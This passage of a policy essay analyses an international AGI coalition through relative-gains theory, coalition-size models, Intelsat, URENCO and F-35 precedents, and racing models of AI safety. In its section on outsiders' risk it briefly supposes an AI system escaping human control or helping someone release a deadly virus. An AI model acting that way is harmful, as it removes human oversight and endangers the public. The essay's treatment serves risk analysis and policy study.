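where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds the gap. He thought k was above zero even between allies.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives an example in which a state gains 25 and its partner gains 60. The state's utility is its own gain minus k times the gap of 35, where k is the weight it puts on its partner gaining more. If k is 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. If k were 0.8, its utility would be −3 and it would refuse.

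Lieshout objected that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state may object to an ally gaining far more than it does, but it will still join the alliance if joining saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy. The allies in MacAskill's plan would be in a similar position if the alternative were an American monopoly.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) argues that states' concern about relative gains comes from the constraints they face, not from their preferences. The main constraint is whether force is a practical option. Suppose, in the same example, that each unit of the partner's lead adds one percentage point to the chance that the partner attacks and takes something worth 100. A lead of 35 then creates an expected loss of 35, more than the 25 the state gains, so it refuses. If the losses from war would deter everyone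 from starting one, the lead creates no expected loss and the state accepts. These numbers are not Powell's, but they show how k can be 1 in one situation and 0 in another while the government's preferences stay the same.

A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), makes a similar point about Powell's later work, that the earlier debate had mistaken an effect of the security environment for a cause. Military budgets fit this view. In 2024 the world spent about 2.5% of its income on armed forces, while Ukraine spent about a third. An AGI that only ran hospitals would probably leave k low, but one that could disable another country's missiles would raise it, even between governments previously on good terms.

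### Does it matter less with more states?

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more states. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of all the others, and k, the weight it puts on the difference, is 0.8. In a world of two states, it refuses a deal that gives it 25 and its partner 60, because its utility would be 25 − 0.8 × 35 = −3. Now add eight states that gain nothing from the deal. The other nine states gain 6.7 on average, so the first state is 18.3 ahead of that average and its utility is 25 + 0.8 × 18.3 = 39.7. It accepts because the deal puts it ahead of eight states and behind only one.

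The argument depends on the average being the right comparison. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, assumed that states compare percentage gains and that new states appear when old ones break up. He found that concern about relative gains can then still inhibit cooperation under many conditions. Comparing percentages can also change which state has reason to object. If the state that gains 25 has an income of 100 and its partner has an income of 1,000, its income grows by 25% and its partner's by 6%.

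Snidal's result suggests that relative gains would matter little between most members of an AGI coalition. The Netherlands, for example, has little reason to refuse a good deal because Japan gets a better one. Relative gains may matter more between the United States and China, since each would probably compare itself with the other rather than with the average state. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are central.

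### The smallest winning coalition

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker studied the extreme case, in which winners gain only what losers lose. He argued that people then form coalitions just large enough to win, because every unnecessary partner takes a share of the prize.

Suppose ten states each have 10 at stake and any majority can take everything from the rest. A coalition of six takes 40 from the other four, or 6.7 per member. A coalition of seven takes 30, or 4.3 per member. A coalition of all ten gains nothing, because there is no one outside it to take from.

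If AGI were mainly a means of dominating others, its sponsors would want only the partners they needed to build it first. The founding members in MacAskill's proposal look a little like such a coalition, since he includes four of them for their role in the chip supply. But Riker expected coalitions to be larger than necessary when their members don't know how large they need to be, and nobody knows which countries' engineers and factories an AGI project will need.

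His theory also gives partners a reason to worry about what happens after they win. He pointed out that the alliances that defeated Napoleon and Germany broke up after their victories. A country that supplied lithography machines might also become unnecessary once the data centres were full. The kill switches and divided model weights in MacAskill's plan would give it some protection, if they worked.

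### What each new holder costs the others

The formula for the size that members would choose can include positional value. So far it has balanced a fixed cost F, which members split, against a crowding cost k for each additional member (a different k from Grieco's). Suppose each extra holder of AGI also costs every existing member r in lost advantage, such as lost exports or a weaker position in a crisis. With n members, each bears

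F/n + (k + r)(n − 1),

which is lowest when n is the square root of F/(k + r). F is again $1,000 billion and k is $10 billion.

| Advantage each member loses per extra holder (r) | Size that members prefer |
|---|---|
| $0 | 10 |
| $30 billion | 5 |
| $90 billion | 3 |
| $240 billion | 2 |
| More than $490 billion | 1 |

A coalition of nine would be preferred only if r were between about $1 billion and $4 billion. Nobody has estimated r, and it must differ between countries. The United States would lose little if Canada had AGI but might lose a great deal if China did. An incumbent would therefore use a separate r for each applicant and admit its closest allies first.

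The loss may also shrink with each new holder, since the second ends a monopoly while the ninth changes very little. If the second holder costs the first $300 billion in lost advantage and each later one costs every member $5 billion, the best coalition size is eight. If the second holder costs the first $800 billion instead, a country does better alone, at a total cost of $1,000 billion compared with $1,025 billion in a coalition of eight. So a government could reasonably insist on a monopoly but, after losing it, welcome half a dozen partners.

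### Keener outsiders and more reluctant members

Positional value makes outsiders more eager to join and members less willing to admit them. Grieco's formula shows both effects. Suppose the United States would gain 50 from building AGI alone and an ally would gain nothing. If they built it together, sharing costs and getting better access to chips, the United States would gain 60 and the ally 25. The table shows how much better off each would be with the coalition than without it.

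| Concern about the gap (Grieco's k) | The ally | The United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 37 | −2 |

The coalition narrows the gap between the United States and its ally from 50 to 35. The ally welcomes this and the United States does not, and their preferences diverge further the more they care about the gap. When k, the weight they put on the gap, is above two thirds, the United States prefers to go alone even though it would be richer in the coalition.

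The ally can change the United States' mind with a small payment. If k is 0.8 and the ally pays the United States 1, the United States gains 61 to the ally's 24 and prefers the coalition again. The payment both enriches the United States and widens the gap. Because the two together gain 85 instead of 50, some payment will always satisfy both, as long as they care equally about the gap. Positional value might therefore change the terms of membership more than the number of members. A newcomer could pay a high price for its shares or accept fewer votes, as the founders in MacAskill's proposal would by giving the United States 52% of the vote.

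Payments are a poor remedy if the lost advantage is military, since few governments would trade their security for money. Britain worked with the United States on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain. The United States lost a partner, and Britain still built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The United States resumed full cooperation in 1958, when Britain also had a hydrogen bomb and secrecy no longer protected much of an advantage.

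### Dominance and dependence

American policy describes AI in terms of staying ahead of other countries. A January 2025 executive order made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. A country that took this language literally would set r very high and admit almost no one to its coalition.

Dominance can mean being the only country with the best AI, or it can mean being the country that supplies everyone else. The American AI exports programme pursues the second, which requires as many customers as possible. Customers who can use a model but cannot train, copy or redirect it do little to reduce the supplier's advantage. Forethought's plan also separates access from control, since the United States would run the project from day to day and could admit many members without giving up much control.

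The United States gives up little under the plan because it keeps control of the AI, but this makes the plan less attractive to its allies, who worry about depending on a supplier that can cut them off. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a disagreement over peace talks. France built its own nuclear weapons partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres in February 2025. An ally with such worries would value a share of control more than better API access, but the United States would be least willing to give up control.

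Voters may be less hostile to other countries' gains than talk of dominance suggests. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) reports a survey experiment conducted during the US-China trade war. When both countries gained from trade, people wanted their own country to gain more. When the other country was losing, concern for it offset this preference. However, people may feel differently about a technology with military uses than about trade.

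### Two superpowers competing for members

The discussion so far has considered only one coalition. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2023) studies what happens when two superpowers each offer a club good and smaller countries can join one club or neither. The model, which is not about AI, places countries on a line according to their political systems, and each superpower chooses where on the line to put its club. A country benefits more from a club that is closer to its own position. Members split the cost, so each new member lowers the cost for the rest.

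In one example, the established superpower is at 0, its challenger is at 1, and three small countries are at ¼, ½ and ¾. Without a challenger, the established power would put its club at ¼ and all three would join. The challenger could then win all three with a club at ½. To prevent this, the established power chooses ½ itself, and the challenger gives up.

| | Club at ¼, no challenger | Club at ½, to deter the challenger |
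|---|---|---|
| Established superpower | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Country at ¼ | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Country at ½ | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Country at ¾ | 0 | 0.125 |

Competition halves the superpower's payoff. It also hurts the country most similar to the superpower, because the superpower is trying to win over countries that are less similar. If China offered a credible alternative to an American AGI coalition, countries with ties to both might get better terms than Canada or Britain.

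If small countries depend more heavily on both superpowers, deterrence fails and the world divides into two clubs. Kikuchi and Liu also simulated the choices of 145 countries between 2006 and 2019, using democracy scores to represent their positions. When they measured dependence by each country's trade with the two powers, China's club overtook the American one in membership in 2017, though the American club had a much larger combined GDP. Some of the growth of China's club reflects better trade data after 2015.

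In this model, both superpowers always welcome another member because the good is non-rival and newcomers share its cost. That would change if AGI had positional value, meaning that it was worth less to a superpower when others had it too. In the example, the established power gets 0.25 from its club of three. If each member's access to AGI reduced that payoff by 0.1, the established power would end up with −0.05 and would rather have no club. But if the challenger would give the three countries the same technology, the established power would lose its advantage anyway and would do better to sign them up itself.

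The rivals are much harder to bring into one coalition. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the AI race as mainly between two states or blocs and addresses the criticism that either would break an agreement to get ahead. The temptation is greatest if a short period of cheating could bring a decisive advantage. But an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because a state that abandons it would face that risk again.

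The United States and China could also agree that nobody should have AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that they lead a coalition to stop progress towards it. Such a coalition could not offer its members exclusive capabilities, but it would assure each rival that the other is not pulling ahead.

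The value of that assurance depends on what a winner could do with its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would necessarily gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also argues that wanting to deny an adversary such an advantage, the usual argument for racing, is an equally good reason to cooperate.

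## What do Intelsat and similar consortia show about exclusive access?

States have owned a strategic technology together before. Intelsat, the consortium on which MacAskill modelled his plan, launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its membership grew for about thirty years. Outsiders could use the satellites too, at the same price as members, so exclusive access does not seem to explain why the consortium held together.

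### Shares, votes and returns

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to raise money and find foreign partners for a global satellite system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Under the terms described in Rose Hadshar and MacAskill's Forethought report on Intelsat, members supplied capital and paid for the circuits they used. In return they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to all inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own earth stations, the ground antennas that link a country's telephone network to a satellite. Their companies won contracts in proportion to each member's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

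Negotiators allocated votes by expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted. Newcomers diluted the founders' votes, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%. The United States also needed partners with 12.5% of the votes to decide fourteen important matters. If sixty days passed without agreement on a budget, a contract or a launch, partners with 8.5% were enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could eventually prevail on these matters without any European votes.

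The Europeans accepted this because the agreements were temporary and they expected, correctly, to bargain from a stronger position later. The permanent treaty, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. It capped any one member at 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors, which ran the system. A decision needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors. The United States could deny the others a two-thirds majority, but it could block a decision only if at least three other governors also opposed it.

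From 1973, each member's share of Intelsat's capital depended on how much it used the satellites. A country that paid 2% of the members' usage charges owned 2% of Intelsat, supplied 2% of any new capital and received 2% of the payouts. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. This is close to the cost-sharing rule that Olson and Zeckhauser wanted for military alliances.

### What outsiders could buy

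Under the treaty, every user paid the same rate for the same type of service, and the Board had to follow that rule when it set terms for telephone companies in non-member countries. Under Intelsat's Operating Agreement, the companion contract that the members' telephone companies signed, an authorised company in a non-member country could apply for approval of an earth station and for satellite capacity, much as a member's company could.

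Many countries used Intelsat without being members. The OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996) counts 135 member countries and about 220 countries, territories and other entities that used the system. The difference overstates the number of non-member states, because some of the users were territories of members. Even the Soviet Union, which did not join until 1991, agreed in 1971 to run one of the two satellite circuits for the hotline between Washington and Moscow through Intelsat.

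Countries outside Intelsat had no vote and no share of its returns. They lost little by missing the returns, because Intelsat aimed to pay investors roughly the world market rate for capital, with an allowance for risk, and a government could have earned about as much elsewhere. Their companies also lost little, because under the permanent treaty Intelsat normally awarded contracts to the best bid in an open international tender, and its manager could license inventions to "Signatories and others".

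Leaving was also easy. A member could withdraw on three months' notice, settle its accounts and then apply for capacity as an outsider at the members' rates. The government of Taiwan, which had joined as the Republic of China, withdrew in December 1976, and the government in Beijing joined eight months later.

The exclusion cost was therefore close to zero. In the ten-state model, a coalition without an exclusive benefit can have at most three members. *Communication Breakdown* (Katkin 2005) reports that Intelsat had 85 founding members in 1971 and 144 members by 2000.

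The two results are consistent because Intelsat's members had almost nothing to save by leaving. They paid for their own circuits and lent money at a market rate, whereas in the model a state that leaves saves a large contribution. Intelsat is evidence that a group can be very large if its members have to contribute little, but not that exclusive service can make states accept a heavy burden. The Montreal Protocol, which banned trade with non-members, is better evidence for that.

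The exclusive rights that did exist applied in members' home markets. The telephone companies that represented their countries in Intelsat, called signatories, generally had the sole right to sell its circuits at home. In Europe they bought a circuit for less than $400 a month and charged customers more than $6,000, according to the OECD. Much of the difference paid for earth stations and land lines, since the satellite accounts for less than a tenth of the cost of satellite service. Even so, the signatories had a profitable monopoly to protect. Many of them also decided which satellite systems could enter their domestic markets, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

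This arrangement kept rival sellers out of members' markets, but it did not keep non-members off the satellites. It gave a country little reason to join, because a telephone monopoly outside Intelsat could buy circuits at the same rate and mark them up just as steeply. A country could earn this profit without joining, just as it could enjoy the cleaner air in Finus and Rübbelke's model without joining.

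### Why so many countries joined

Joining Intelsat was cheap. The smallest permitted share was 0.05% of the capital, which the Operating Agreement initially capped at $500 million, so a poor country could get a vote in the Assembly for about $250,000.

The network also became more valuable to each country as others connected to it. Intelsat described its access to almost every other country as its "key competitive advantage". Suppose 100 countries are connected, and each link is worth 1 to each of the two countries it connects. If they refuse another applicant, it loses 100 and each of them loses 1, so together they lose as much as the applicant and it makes no sense to refuse. An AGI coalition would not harm itself in this way by closing an outsider's account, so it would lack one of the forces that made Intelsat grow.

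At first, only the United States could launch communications satellites for the West. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. According to Hadshar and MacAskill, they mainly wanted access to the technology and a say in running the system. The benefits reserved for members probably mattered to this small group of industrial countries, but the satellite service itself was the least exclusive benefit.

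American control of rockets worked as a form of exclusion for about a decade. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a pair of Franco-German communications satellites, only if their owners did not use them commercially. The condition protected Intelsat's income, but it also strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in December 1979. Other countries later used Ariane to launch satellites that competed with Intelsat's.

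The Cold War gave the United States a reason to want more Intelsat members than it needed. COMSAT had raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government signed, so it could have built the system without foreign money. But the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a success that would impress poorer countries. Imposing an American system on them would have spoiled the effect. In Buchanan's theory, members admit newcomers only as long as the savings from sharing the cost outweigh the crowding, but the United States also gained a political benefit from each new member.

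The Soviet Union and its allies set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat in 1971, two years after Intelsat had reached every continent. Intersputnik gave each member one vote regardless of size, but it stayed small. This is little evidence of whether states prefer a club with exclusive benefits, because the Soviet Union had few international calls to carry and did not try very hard to compete. It does suggest that equal votes do little to attract members when the other network already connects nearly everyone.

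Members did not have to be on good terms. In 1978, socialist Vietnam declared that it would keep the membership South Vietnam had taken out. Israel and several Arab states belonged at the same time, though Algeria, Kuwait and Lebanon attached declarations that joining did not mean recognising Israel. Enemies could share the system because they could do little harm to one another with a telephone circuit.

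### How the substitutes arrived

The interim agreements did not allow members to set up their own regional satellite systems. This was the closest Intelsat came to the ban on outside training runs in MacAskill's plan. The restriction ended as the allies became better able to build satellites.

The permanent treaty replaced the ban with a duty to consult. A member that wanted a separate international system had to show its plans to the Assembly of Parties, which then made recommendations on whether the system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The treaty never defined that phrase, according to a legal analysis on the website of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. Systems built solely for national security were exempt. By the mid-1990s Intelsat was phasing out the test for smaller systems. MacAskill's ban at least sets a number that inspectors can check, but the pressure to relax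 it would also come from members' own companies learning to do more.

Intelsat lost some of its business to domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and to regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost ordinary calls between two points to fibre-optic cables. International telephone service fell from 60% of its revenue in 1992 to 52% in 1994. By 2000, Katkin reports, Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the Equator.

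Because Intelsat had to charge all users the same price, competition reduced its investors' earnings more than it otherwise would have. Suppose half of its users could switch to a cable that costs them 40, while the other half have no cable and would pay 70. Intelsat could earn 55 per user by charging each group a different price, but at most 40 per user with a single price. Cables therefore lowered prices even for poor countries they did not reach, at the shareholders' expense. Forethought cites this as one reason rich countries stopped supporting the organisation.

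In a coalition that does depend on an exclusive benefit, substitutes would also reduce the number of members. In the model with a fixed benefit, a benefit of 31.5 is just enough to hold ten states together. If a state that left could get a substitute worth 25 to it after paying for it, losing the coalition's version would leave it only 6.5 worse off, which is enough to hold five states together but not six.

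Intelsat's membership kept growing while alternatives to it improved. Members stayed but moved their calls to those alternatives, and because investment shares were based on use, their investment in Intelsat shrank too. An AGI coalition could fade in the same way. Its members might attend every meeting while their ministries and companies ran most of their work on cheaper models from elsewhere, and the decline would not show up in the number of signatories.

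The United States, Intelsat's largest member, ended the consortium. After the Cold War it had less reason to care who supplied telephone calls to developing countries, and its private satellite companies objected to competing with an organisation that paid no tax. In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which mandated privatisation and used access to the American market as leverage. Privatisation began in July 2001, and private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in January 2005.

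Many developing countries, especially those that no other international carrier served, feared higher prices. Some also feared that Washington would use its authority over the new company to disconnect governments it disliked. Katkin considers both risks remote, because the company had to keep serving these countries at rates no higher than before, and because American law and trade commitments protected their connections. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, still oversees the company's duties but owns no satellites. According to ITSO (2026), it now supervises the Luxembourg company SES, which acquired Intelsat in July 2025.

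It is worrying for an AGI coalition that the country that depended least on Intelsat could force the change by writing the law, when the countries that depended on it most had the most to lose.

### Ships, centrifuges and fighter jets

Other consortia have drawn the line between members and outsiders in different places.

| Consortium | What outsiders could get | What members kept for themselves | Member states |
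|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Service at the same rates | Votes and a right to technical data | 144 in 2000 |
| Inmarsat | Service for ships of all nations | Votes and a share of the returns | About 80 in the mid-1990s |
| URENCO | Enriched uranium | Centrifuge technology | 3 |
| F-35 | Aircraft, if Washington approved | A role in development | 9, later 8 |

Governments established Inmarsat in 1976 to improve distress and safety communications at sea. It copied much of Intelsat's structure, and the Soviet Union was a member from the start. Members had a selfish reason to give outsiders access, because the ship closest to a sinking British freighter might be from a country that had never joined. Members of an AGI coalition may have a similar reason to share some AI safety tools, such as a warning system for stolen models.

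URENCO is the most like an AGI project of the four, because its technology can also be used to make weapons. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the part used in reactor fuel and bombs. URENCO sells enrichment to power companies in many countries but keeps the centrifuge designs secret. Customers have little reason to join because they can buy the fuel, and members have a strong reason not to invite them because every new holder of the technology is another possible source of a bomb. The consortium still belongs to the same three countries more than half a century later.

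Urenco has also found a way to let others use its centrifuges without learning how to build them. In 2006 the French company Areva bought half of the firm that makes them. Under a treaty between France and the three Urenco governments, France can operate the centrifuges but has no access to the secret designs. An AGI coalition would be doing something similar if it let a state run a sealed copy of a model in that state's own data centre.

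URENCO had only three members, but its secrecy still failed badly at least once. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The leak did not break up the consortium, because commercial customers still preferred to buy from URENCO and Pakistan wanted weapons rather than a share of the fuel market. Leaked AGI technology might likewise do great harm to the world's safety but much less to the coalition's business.

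The F-35 programme is the clearest recent case of a consortium removing a member. The United States developed the fighter with eight partner countries, which helped pay for it and whose companies made parts. Turkey, one of the partners, planned to buy 100 aircraft. The United States expelled Turkey in July 2019, after it accepted delivery of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that the system's radar would gather data on how to detect the F-35.

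| Consequence of expelling Turkey | Estimate by the US Department of Defense in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Work that Turkish companies would lose over the programme's life | More than $9 billion |
| Cost to the United States of finding other suppliers | $500 million to $600 million |

Expulsion therefore cost Turkey at least fifteen times what it cost the United States, not counting the aircraft Turkey could no longer buy or the sales Lockheed Martin lost. The United States had threatened expulsion in advance, and the threat proved credible, but Turkey took the Russian missiles anyway. Its government wanted to show that it could choose its own suppliers, and it may have hoped until the end that the United States would back down. A model that compares the monetary costs and benefits of membership would probably have predicted that Turkey would give up the missiles.

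A coalition will find it hardest to punish the members whose contributions matter most. The F-35 program could expel Turkey because other firms could make the more than 900 parts that Turkey supplied. Expelling the Netherlands from an AGI coalition would be much harder, because no other country could replace its lithography machines.

Turkey also sped up work on its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in February 2024. The prototype used American engines, so Turkey still depended on the United States. But exclusion had given Turkey more reason to build a substitute, as it had with Ariane.

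All four consortia were willing to sell their product to at least some outsiders. The two with dangerous technology kept it among a few members and chose their customers, while the two that became large asked little of their members and posed no threat to anyone. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and the founders' aims differed too much for a clean comparison, but none of the four was a large coalition that held together by denying outsiders something valuable.

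### How well Intelsat fits AGI

Hadshar and MacAskill claim that Intelsat is a useful model if governments want an AGI project, but not that such a project is desirable. They list four ways AGI differs from satellites and conclude that none rules the model out.

AGI's potential benefits are much larger than Intelsat's. The satellite communications market is estimated at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion. Allies might therefore accept terms that favour the United States, because even a small share of the gains would be enormous. This argument works for allies that care about absolute gains, but it is less convincing for the United States, which would be giving up that share and could no longer count on a propaganda victory in return.

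AGI also matters more to the military. In the satellite era, armed forces built separate classified systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. Civilian and military uses of AI would be harder to separate, because the same model might serve a bank and plan a cyberattack. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or giving full access to a few founders and restricted access to everyone else. Either arrangement would resemble URENCO more than Intelsat, which 144 countries joined.

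Governments were also more deeply involved in satellite communications from the beginning than they have been in AI. They had treated communications as a strategic asset for at least half a century, and the US government had a monopoly on launches, so it could overrule AT&T, the telephone giant that wanted to build its own satellite network for rich countries. In AI, private companies own almost all the chips, and their models are already on sale in most of the world. A coalition formed now would therefore face substitutes from its first day, whereas Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than ten years.

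Finally, the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. For satellites, it needed them to agree on radio frequencies and allow earth stations, but it did not need their technology. For advanced chips, it does. Hadshar and MacAskill expect this to make a deal more attractive to both sides but slower to negotiate, because allies with more bargaining power can hold out for better terms. Intelsat's history fits this. The interim agreements, negotiated when Europe was weak, took two years. The permanent ones took four years from the opening conference to the date they took effect, although they also involved many more countries.

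One objection to the analogy is that more partners mean more leaks. Defenders can reply that some spread of knowledge is desirable because it prevents one state from holding all the power, and that a coalition could share only part of what it knows. But free access to all technical data was one of the few benefits that Intelsat's founding members received and outsiders did not. A coalition that withheld its technical data from members for safety would have to offer them some other benefit.

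Countries that bought Intelsat circuits without joining put nobody at risk, and those that launched competing satellites took away revenue at worst. Intelsat's members also never had to give up anything to make the world safer, so outsiders could not benefit from safety they hadn't helped provide. In an AGI coalition, by contrast, a member might have to delay a profitable model while a non-member went ahead with a dangerous one.

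## Does AI built by outsiders undo the advantage of a club?

A coalition can cut off an outsider's access to its benefits, but it cannot protect its members from an accident in the outsider's laboratory. If an AI system escaped human control or helped someone release a deadly virus, the damage would spread beyond the state that built it. Members are safe only if every developer capable of causing a catastrophe avoids one, including developers in states that never joined.

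Suppose ten developers work inside a coalition, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.995^10, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% risk. Two more developers work outside the coalition to looser standards, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| Who is building | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
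|---|---|
| Ten members | 4.9% |
| Ten members and two outsiders | 14.2% |
| The same, if members halve their risk | 12.0% |
| The same, if outsiders halve their risk | 9.6% |
| Twelve members, all meeting the 0.5% standard | 5.8% |

The two outsiders almost triple the total risk. Even if the members were perfectly safe, the risk would be 9.75%. Removing a percentage point of risk helps about equally whether it comes from a member or an outsider, but the outsiders account for ten of the roughly fifteen points. Those ten are probably also easier to remove, because careless developers have not yet taken the simplest precautions.

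MacAskill's plan would merge the members' projects into one. If that project also had a 0.5% risk, the total risk with two outsiders would be 10.2%, nearly all of it from the outsiders.

The calculation assumes that accidents are independent. If all ten members relied on the same flawed method, they would tend to fail together, and their combined risk would be closer to 0.5% than to 4.9%.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

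In the ten-state model, the amount of the public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other possibilities. Varian explains them with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

- Total effort: one wall defends the city, and its strength depends on the work of all the builders together.
- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and attackers come over the lowest point.
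- Best shot: there are several walls, and only the highest one matters.

Barrett later sorted global public goods in the same way in his book *Why Cooperate?*, and Anomaly's (2009) review of the same name gives his examples. Slowing climate change takes the total effort of many countries. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to stop it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot good, because one country's missiles would save everybody.

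Of the different kinds of AI risk, misuse is the closest to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help making a virus will look for the capable model with the fewest safeguards, and if that model complies, refusals by the others don't prevent the harm.

Loss of control is more like total effort, because the developers' risks roughly add up, as they do in the table. Racing again resembles a weakest link, because a developer that would prefer to go slowly may feel it has to match the pace of its least careful serious rival.

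Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their builders intend, is the best candidate for a best-shot problem, since one discovery could serve every developer. But the discovery protects the world only if all the dangerous developers use it, so applying it is close to a weakest-link problem.

Blomquist and colleagues, an Oxford-led group that includes researchers from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, apply the same three categories to AI safety. They class writing common testing standards as total effort, and warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with lighter rules. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest link, so they would prioritize establishing these in every country where developers build or deploy AI. Their best-shot examples are breakthroughs such as better methods of formal verification, meaning mathematical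 proof that a program behaves as specified.

### Who free-rides in each case

The incentive to free-ride depends on the category. With ten identical states again, and b and c both equal to 1, a unit of safety is worth 1 to each state and contributing q units costs q²/2.

| How efforts combine | What the states do separately | What would be best for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Each contributes 1 | Each contributes 10 |
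| Weakest link | Each contributes up to 1 | Each contributes 1 |
| Best shot | One contributes 1, the rest nothing | One contributes 10, the rest nothing |

With a weakest-link good, a state that does less than the others lowers its own safety too, so it cannot free-ride. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, prove that identical states need no treaty in this case. But they still have to trust one another, because if each expects the others to do nothing, its own best choice is to do nothing too. These states therefore need reassurance about one another more than exclusive benefits.

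With a best-shot good, the state that contributes gets 0.5 and the other nine get 1 each, so every state would rather another state contributed. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is generally worse for best-shot goods than in the standard case, and milder for weakest-link goods. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three games, moving one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

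One state may still supply a best-shot good if it wants it badly enough. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett gives the example of the polio vaccine, which was worth more to the United States alone than it cost. He contrasts it with vaccines for tropical diseases, which rich countries have little reason of their own to develop. The leading AI developers likewise have a reason to learn how to control their own models, but less reason to work on dangers that mainly affect other people.

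But states differ, and this brings free-riding back. Suppose one of the ten values a unit of safety at only 0.2, perhaps because it is behind and cares more about catching up. It then contributes 0.2 units. The other nine would each like a safety level of 1, but with a weakest-link good they can do no better than match the 0.2 units, so each gets a payoff of 0.18 instead of 0.5.

One of the nine could improve the outcome by paying the reluctant state. If the two agree to maximise their joint payoff, both contribute 0.6 and the other eight match them. The reluctant state is 0.08 worse off before compensation, so the payer must give it at least that much. If it gives exactly 0.08, the payer ends with 0.34, nearly twice what it had, while the other eight get 0.42 each without paying any compensation. If a second state joined the agreement as a payer, the gains would be too small to stop one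 payer from withdrawing and letting the other pay alone.

Caparrós and Finus show that this pattern is general. An agreement that raises safety above the level set by the least interested state is never stable without payments. Payments make at least one such agreement stable, and for some patterns of inequality it can include every state. So with weakest-link risks, states free-ride mainly on whoever pays the reluctant ones.

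The weakest-link problem gets worse over time. Varian shows that a system that depends on its weakest part becomes less reliable as more people are responsible for it, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds taking care very burdensome. The same would hold for AI as more states learn to build dangerous systems.

### Racing

An outsider may run a 5% risk because it is cutting corners to avoid coming second, even if it is no more foolish than the members. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in 2013. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise destroys everything.

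A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing to that rival.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by taking less precaution than the leader by that amount, so it would get s − Δ by winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It holds back as long as Δ is at least es. The leader can therefore afford a precaution level of

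s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

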